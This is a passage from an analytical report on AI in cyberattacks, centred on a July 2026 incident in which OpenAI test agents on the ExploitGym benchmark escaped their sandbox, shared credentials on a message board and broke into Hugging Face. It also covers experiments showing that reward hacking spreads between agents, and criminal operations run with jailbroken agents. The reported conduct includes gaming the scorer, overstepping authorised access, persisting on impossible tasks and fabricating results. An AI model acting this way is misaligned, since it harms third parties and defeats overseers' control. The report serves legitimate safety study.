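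If the tasks were all alike and their steps independent, a rise from 21% to 64% would mean that the help removed about 70% of the failures at individual steps. Not all of that improvement came from the person, because the assisted agent also cleared its memory after each part of a task and kept only a short report, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped it concentrate. The benchmark cannot separate the effect of the person's planning and corrections from the effect of clearing the memory. Every task also had a known solution, and a guide who knows the solution has an advantage over an attacker facing an unfamiliar system. Even with help, the agent failed 12 tasks, in some cases because it kept trying the wrong kind of attack.

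The third comparison seems to point the other way. In *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a fully autonomous system broke into seven services on a practice machine in 84% of 70 runs. PentestGPT, a tool that advises a person who carries out the work, managed 19%. Both used GPT-4o. But the person using PentestGPT could only copy and paste or write simple prompts that followed the tool's own suggestions. They could not contribute any expertise, and a run counted as a failure if they intervened more than three times. PentestGPT normally relies on its user to look up information about the target, check possible flaws and choose what to do next (*PentestAgent*, Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The 19% therefore reflects a user who contributed almost nothing, so it is not evidence that a skilled person makes an agent worse.

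The services were also old and had well-known flaws, and when the agent had to guess a password, the researchers gave it a short list that included the right one. A high score on these targets therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do against well-defended ones.

*APT-Agent* is more informative about error correction. GPT-4o often invented the names of attack tools, so the system checks each name against a list of 3,253 real ones and substitutes the closest match. A second component records every command and whether it worked, so that the agent doesn't repeat its failures. Without these two components, the success rate fell from 84% to 54%. By the same rough calculation as before, they removed about 70% of the failures, as much as the person and the tidier memory did in *AUTOPENBENCH*, although on different tasks. Ordinary software can therefore do some of the correcting that people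 used to do. However, the name check relied on a list of correct answers, and there is no such list for checking whether a plausible software flaw is real.

### Attackers' own records

Benchmarks give every system the same tasks, but real attackers choose tasks that suit them and differ widely in skill. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of prompt logs that attackers had left behind. Prompt logs are the records AI coding tools keep of users' requests. The researchers concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them.

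One novice wanted a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions to send it from. An AI model wrote the whole tool, and the novice's questions showed little understanding of how it worked. The tool had the basic functions, but when something went wrong, the novice could only ask the same model to fix its own mistakes, and the model had begun to object. The novice had a clear goal, but their *c* in the formula was close to zero.

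The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus were far more skilled. They divided the work of a break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 procedures for them to follow. The toolkit could then go from researching a victim to securing lasting access with nobody involved. It ran several campaigns over months and compromised a series of victims, mostly in Southeast Asia. Each campaign was a delegated operation once it had begun, but the operators' skill still mattered because they had done much of the dividing of work into tasks beforehand.

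Talos does not say how many logs it collected, and attackers who leave logs behind may be more careless than most. Its researchers also judged an attacker's skill partly from the same records that showed the results, so an attacker might look more skilled just because their project went well. The study is convincing evidence that skill matters, but it cannot measure how much. It also does not show that AI is useless to novices, since the novice it describes obtained a tool they probably could not have written.

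### When direction stops helping

People can also spoil steps that were right. If a person repairs a failed step with probability *c* and wrongly changes a correct one with probability *d*, each step succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, and the person helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pd*. Someone who repairs 80% of failures can spoil almost 9% of the correct steps of a model that is right 90% of the time and still help. If the model is right 99% of the time, they can spoil only 0.8%. If they spoil 2% of that model's correct steps, its chance of completing 20 steps falls from 82% to 64%. As models improve, a person has fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to spoil, so a supervisor whose repair and error rates stay the same can go from useful to harmful.

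*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and results were worse for decisions than for creative work. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI at the task, and badly where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision.

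These experiments predate current models, and many concerned single judgments with no immediate sign of who was right. In an operation, failure is often obvious, because even someone who could not have done a step can notice a closed account or a crashed program. So a person can be worse than an AI model at every step and still be useful for noticing when a step fails. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings apply more directly to steps whose failure is hard to see, such as deciding whether a suspected flaw is real.

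In chess, the value of human direction declined as programs improved. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the computers and comparing their suggestions. Programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one during a game is much more likely to weaken the move than to improve it. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which made it unusually easy for programs to overtake the people directing them.

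Security work had not reached that point in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* collected reports from companies testing the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 flaws with them, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, found Mythos better at auditing code than at confirming that an attack would work. Cisco wrote that a frontier model's claims are wrong so often that its output is worthless unless someone reviews it. These companies sell security expertise, so they have a reason to stress the need for it, but the curl project, which sells none, also had to weed out false alarms.

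Software is already taking over some of this reviewing. False alarms at Palo Alto Networks became rarer as the company taught the models about the systems they were searching. Cisco got better results by having the models state their claims in a checkable form and then check them than by telling the models to be careful. This also saves time for reviewers, who can read only a limited number of reports in a day.

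The need for expert review limits attackers less than it might seem. Lee Klarich, chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers would not face the same learning curve as defenders, because they already specialize in exploiting software. The people behind Hephaestus have that expertise, but the novice with the televisions does not.

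## What happens when an AI system plans and adapts on its own?

When no person is directing it, an agent has to detect its own failures and decide how to respond. It works in a loop of five steps. The agent observes its task and the latest results, plans what to do next, and acts by requesting a tool, which the scaffold then runs. It then checks the outcome against its goal and revises the plan if something went wrong. The loop ends when the agent submits its work, gives up or runs out of budget. A single model often does the planning, checking and revising in one stretch of written reasoning, so the steps are not usually separate programs.

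*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a harmless example, a programming task in which an agent can list, read and write files, run some tests and submit its work. The agent reads the problem, writes a program and runs the tests, and one of them fails. It looks for a mistake, changes the program and tries again, but the same test fails because the answer in the test file is wrong. The instructions forbid writing code to fit particular test inputs, and tell an agent that cannot finish the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent therefore stops trying to pass the test, but a cheating agent breaks the rule by making its program return the wrong answer. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

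### Where an unintended aim can enter

A person can cause trouble before the loop begins by stating the goal loosely, like the charity owner who asked for as much money as possible and did not mention honesty. An explicit rule does not always solve this. All of Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating, but when the instructions also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that did not get that sentence. The added sentence told the agents how the system would judge their work, and this conflicted with the rule.

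Training can produce the same conflict. Developers reward what they can measure, such as passing tests, as a stand-in for what they want, such as working software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well but is not the intended behavior. OpenAI found examples in the training of models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a page with no way of setting it. It gained administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

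The size of the penalty for cheating matters too. Suppose success scores 1, admitting failure scores 0, and an agent caught cheating scores −*k*. If a cheat succeeds with probability *q*, cheating scores *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* on average, which is better than admitting failure whenever *k* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*). At a 10% chance of success, a penalty slightly above one ninth of the reward makes honesty the better choice. With no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating the better choice. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found no penalty in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune. An agent received the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or got caught. An evaluation score does not itself change a model, so this would matter only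 if the agents thought about their scores as they worked, which they did at length, or if training had taught them to act as though cheating carried no penalty.

Persistence makes every other problem worse, because an agent that cannot succeed but does not stop keeps returning to the revise step with fewer legitimate methods left each time. If it has a 1% chance of trying something forbidden on each pass, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 passes. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent kept working and eventually tried to break through the restriction.

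The last source is intermediate aims that are useful for almost any task, such as getting access to more systems, login details or computing time. An agent can adopt one of these aims for a good reason while planning, then keep pursuing it after the reason no longer applies. Of the four sources, all but the loosely stated goal were clearly present in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company.

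### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

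OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had wanted to see the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products and used model versions that refused fewer such requests. It also did not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

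The agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting software flaws and found a way to leave messages for one another. The dates below come from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
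| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
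| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside its systems, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They ran their own code on 41 of its machines, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

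Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how hard it is to identify the threat model from the victim's side. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. But it could not tell which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Either would have fitted an attack that a criminal had delegated to AI, and only OpenAI knew what instructions the agents had received.

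### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR's inquiry gives a different explanation. Within hours of starting the message board in July, agents had worked out a general way to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not make that check, so although the agents' loop worked as designed, they were checking their progress against a rule that did not apply. They could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

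METR took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label their reasons for joining. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking infrastructure or credentials more generally. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the numbers could make the agents' motives look more reasonable than they were.

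OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The evidence for persistence is especially strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

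OpenAI supports its reward hacking explanation with training records in which cheating and probing of the environment became more common over time. The records fit this explanation but do not prove that training caused the attack. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose, so this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

Communication made the agents more capable as well as more willing. Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has a 1% chance of solving any one of them. A lone agent completes all five about once in ten billion attempts. If 300 agents try every step and share each solution, at least one solves a given step 95% of the time, and the group completes the attack 78% of the time. A real group would do worse, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. METR also found that the agents sometimes duplicated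 or disrupted each other's work. Still, METR judged that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

### How cheating spreads between agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 joined the attack. Some gave up their own chance of passing so the others could learn more about the scorer. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

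Redwood Research suggests that training agents to work in teams could cause such behavior. Training discourages a helper agent from ignoring other agents' instructions or the methods they are already using, because that would make it less useful. If most of its contact with other agents has been in teams like this, it may treat any agent as a colleague or a manager.

Vaid conducted 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents running six commercial models, to test whether bad behavior spreads in this way. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data. The agents did the programming task with the faulty test, and many could see a record of their teammates' work. In teams where the agents' own work produced this record, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

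Rejecting the cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. A simpler explanation is that the record showed agents a program that passed when no honest program could. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the identical cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, but many copied it even when it was marked as rejected.

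Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in every network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbors' effect, because Vaid controlled only the planted cheater's position and a tempting problem would produce more cheats throughout a network. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

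Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In the networks, cheating on the first problem reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they warned the others about the faulty test. In the team experiments, a warning was much less effective when the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents objected on the message board, but by then the others had plenty of evidence that the methods worked.

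The models differed too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the networks used only one model, so the percentages would not carry over to an attack on a company. The experiments still show that a model that rarely cheats alone can cheat most of the time in a group, without any change to the model.

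### A failure of containment or a choice of harmful means?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with news reports that the agents had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he said the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. If he is right, the attack was a failure of containment, and the people who ran the test are accountable for it.

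A lot of evidence supports this view. Some OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and others let the test continue after the alert in June. The company had a good reason to turn off its filters, which would have hidden what the models could do. Its reason for leaving out monitoring is less clear, since monitoring need not lower a model's score. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

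But Woodward's description leaves out that OpenAI had asked the agents to use one flaw in one target. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but would help with its goal. Others read the same message board and left, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Weak containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why some attacked and others refused.

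The attack therefore counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, even if the agents' written reasoning does not reflect what drove them. This does not mean the agents were hostile to people. METR found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that they aimed their attempts to hide cheating at the automated scorer.

OpenAI's most important finding supports both readings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's scaffold with ChatGPT's standing instructions. OpenAI had the scaffold and instructions before the attack but did not use them, which makes the company more accountable. But standing instructions do not remove a model's knowledge of how to hack, so much of the drop probably came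 from the model choosing different methods. The tendency to choose harmful methods was therefore real and depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, and its phrase "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average.

The two readings are compatible. People created the opportunity and missed the warnings, and the agents chose a method that nobody had asked for. OpenAI did one of the four jobs, setting the goal. The agents did the other three by breaking the goal into parts, carrying out the steps and correcting their errors, and they also added an aim of their own. The incident is therefore a case of autonomous agency, unlike attacks that a criminal or a government orders.

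Hacking law is poorly suited to such a case. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website. OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face, and a court cannot charge the agents whose reasoning acknowledged the problem, because they are not people.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Its scale was unusual, but agents had broken rules in similar ways before. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the unreleased model had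 also escaped during other tests, without breaking into another company.

A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that took part, seven would have remained, and it took only one to find and share the login details. But those seven would have had far fewer others to copy or recruit, so the attack might have shrunk much more than a hundredfold.

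## Who did what in the AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026?

In the best-documented criminal and government attacks of 2025 and 2026, a person always chose the purpose. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. People and AI divided the other three jobs in very different ways. Some attackers split up the work and checked the results, while others typed a few words and went away. Published accounts often describe this division only by the share of the work that AI did, which can be high even when a person made every important decision.

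### Operations run by people

*One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking man who ran a channel on the messaging service Telegram while posing as a patriotic American veteran. He started the channel in 2021 and began using AI, mainly Google's Gemini, in September 2025. Trend Micro came across his unprotected server in May 2026 and concluded that he wanted his readers' cryptocurrency, not political influence. He never asked Gemini for pro-Russian content, and he called his subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to deceive.

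The man chose the persona, the audience and the fraud. Gemini wrote the software and turned news stories into posts in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. Each post went to him for approval, though he could switch this step off when he was away. One night, while he apparently slept, the new system posted every 20 minutes for nine hours, and some of the supposed veteran's posts contained Russian slang. He noticed when he came back and complained to Gemini, which restricted the posting hours.

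Trend Micro later analysed more than 200 of his Gemini sessions from one month. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he wrote 11% of the text, and that the researchers credited Gemini with 80% of the technical design, all of the coding and 90% of the debugging. Gemini also contributed to the planning, proposing improvements 59 times without being asked, according to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026).

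In one session, he had to move the server he used to control eight hijacked computers at a dental clinic. He gave Gemini a one-line instruction, and it moved the server in six minutes, fixing several faults along the way. This part of the campaign was close to a delegated operation, but Trend Micro's first report, on what appears to be the same session, describes him and Gemini debugging together afterwards, in a phase that lasted more than two and a half hours. Gemini could work from error messages when a connection failed, but a post at four in the morning produces no error message, so the man had to notice that problem himself.

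The campaign's results were modest. The man obtained the passwords of 29 website administrators, got into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. The digital token he promoted brought in no meaningful money, and his chatbot was broken when Trend Micro examined it. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, but it had already run for more than four years without AI, so the size of its audience is a poor measure of what AI added.

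People also ran the operation behind an exploit that Google reported in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many victims at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the attackers still needed a working password. Google believes this was the first zero-day exploit it had found that criminals developed with AI.

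Google inferred this from the program itself, which contained tutorial-like explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program. Google also believes that a model found the flaw, but the features are weaker evidence for that, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the targeted software's logic, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss.

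Nobody had removed the invented score, so any human review was probably not very thorough. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use. Google worked with the software's makers to fix the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

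In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed a campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against dozens of targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people in "strategic supervisory roles" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*). People had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign, according to *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

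The attackers had built software that broke each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to Claude, tracked progress and moved from one phase to the next. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic calling Claude the "execution engine" of this larger system. So humans had done much of the decomposition before the attacks began.

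Claude still made choices within each phase. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reports that Claude decided what to examine next without waiting for the operators and changed its approach when it met unexpected systems. It also collected and compressed the data worth stealing. A person directed the last step, downloading the data to the attackers' own machine. Guru and colleagues suggest that the operators kept control of the most consequential decisions.

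Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login credentials that did not work, according to Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Checking such claims would have used up some of the time the AI saved.

Outside experts doubted Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Anthropic probably exaggerated its claim and played down the human role, and that some researchers suspected marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports similar disagreement about how autonomous the operation was.

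Part of the dispute is about what to count. At the peak of the attack, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, according to Fortune (2025). If a campaign involves 1,000 requests by the AI and five decisions by a person, the AI performs 99.5% of the actions, but the campaign might fail if any one of those decisions were missing. Anthropic's percentage can therefore be accurate even if its critics are right that people remained essential. The percentage is also hard to check, since Anthropic holds the records and has a commercial interest in its models appearing capable. However, Anthropic itself reported the fabricated credentials, which make Claude look less capable.

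The campaign was unusual for its time. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of them had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The espionage group used 30 techniques, and several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more. The group stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the techniques together.

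Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so these figures do not come from a random sample of attackers. The share of accounts it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may come from better detection, but they also saw more people of low and moderate skill using models in live operations.

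### Attackers who delegate

Google's report for the third quarter of 2026, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes a thief who handed more of the work to AI, using a coding chatbot, a prompt and written agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the search for weak systems, dealt with faults and switched internet addresses, all without manual intervention, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

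SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then assembled the agents. The agents followed prepared playbooks, files that told them how to proceed. These broke the work into steps in advance, so the attacker had less to do once the agents were running. The chatbot had helped with the planning and may have drafted some of the playbooks.

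The operator in Operation Snowball gave even less direction. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, found the attacker's working folder open on the internet, with more than 70 session transcripts in it. They show an agent spending more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash. The operator had given it a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters (instructions meant to override a model's safety training), and the transcripts contain no refusals.

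Infosecurity Magazine describes the operator's messages as brief, some as short as "Go on" and "Stop". Others set the range of machines to attack, excluded three of them, and asked about weaknesses on the agent's list. The agent did the rest. When security software blocked one attempt, the agent tried another approach without being told to, and when the software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement.

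In an interview quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, Malbear's founder Anna Pham said that the operator mostly reviewed progress and set the next objective. She added that the agent was not rogue, since it did exactly what its operator had set it up to do. The two-word messages therefore do not mean that the operator was unimportant, and even a one-word message such as "stop" can end an attack.

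The extent of the damage is less certain. The agent claimed in its reports to have accessed subscribers' billing records and what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear does not say in the post whether any victim confirmed this, or whether all 13 hosted organisations were breached. The agent treated the campaign as a game and awarded itself up to 2,000 points for a single break-in. An agent's own score is poor evidence of what it stole, given how often Claude overstated its results in the espionage campaign.

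One person can also run several such operations at once. In an investigation called BOSSAI, the security company Acronis found an operator who had connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools and used ordinary chat apps to assign tasks and monitor progress. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports activity involving government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico. Several of the tools ran without requiring approval. The operator acted more like a team manager than a tool user, but still chose the tasks.

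The agent allowed to go furthest without a person was one that Symantec, another security company, captured in the summer of 2026. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The attackers' software looked for such services so that it could run on somebody else's model at that person's expense, and it sent the decoy its complete instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the model was to find targets, break in, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, using about 74 tools and taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

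All this is evidence of what the operators intended. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy did not run the tools, and Symantec's report gives no number of victims, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. So nobody has shown that the agent could complete a long attack, let alone one of 100,000 steps.

Its purpose did make long unattended runs more plausible. Errors build up over a long attack on one organisation, but a search for any poorly protected server consists of many short, separate attempts. If an agent spends 20 steps on each target, 100,000 steps cover 5,000 targets, and a 1% success rate would yield 50 break-ins. An operator who doesn't care which victims the agent finds has much less need to correct its mistakes.

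### Exploits with no human in the loop

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers run fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. On 16 November, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its evidence was exploit_agent, a system it found on an exposed server.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a system that ran three stages of an attack without a person. When the makers of a popular web application announced a fix, the system's agents worked out the flaw from the changes, wrote an exploit and launched it. A person had built or installed the system and connected it to several AI models. These human decisions were made before the attack, and the system was fast because nobody had to repeat them for each flaw. A Russian-language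 comment in its settings labelled the model access keys as being for an exploit_agent "pilot". Victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Less changed between Google's two reports than first appears. CyberInsider says the September statement was about zero-days, meaning that Google had not seen attackers both discover and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The flaws that exploit_agent targeted already had patches, which gave it a strong hint about where to look. The software's makers had therefore given it some of the help that Fort gave the cheap models by isolating a function.

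The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not establish that an exploit written by the system let the attackers in. Google also does not give the number of victims. The stolen data shows that the operator was an active criminal, but not how often the automated part of the operation succeeded, and the word "pilot" suggests that this part was still being tested. Google nevertheless expects attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

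Attackers do not have to build such a system. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that criminals had been using since at least August. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* explains that the user states an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that AI agents run with minimal human input. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to one the user chooses. Some attackers gained privileged access to an organisation in under three hours after first targeting it.

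The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In the Talos study, the skilled operators of Hephaestus had to write procedures for their agents, whereas ARTEX users can download a comparable system. The person who intends harm therefore need not be the person who designed the workflow. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, saying it was only for authorised testing, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation.

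The evidence for the reported damage varies. The best-supported case is a set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The alert also covers an attack on customers of a cloud backup service. Some news reports say the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this is how many they tried to sign in to. Amazon, which recorded ARTEX agents on its own decoy systems, could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

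The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives further evidence that ARTEX works at scale. It cites the security company CrowdStrike, which linked the program to a Chinese group that breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The FBI finds ARTEX most effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. The program's heavy traffic can set off alarms.

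### How the cases came to light

Many of these operations are public only because someone left a server open. That is how investigators found the fake veteran, Operation Snowball and exploit_agent. Hackers had also accidentally exposed the prompt logs that Talos studied, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In another case, reported by CybersecAsia, the agent itself published the access keys, target lists and session logs by starting a web server in the attacker's working folder.

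An operator who rarely checks on an agent is more likely to miss such a mistake, so evidence from open servers may make delegation look more common than it is. More careful attackers could be delegating more or less.

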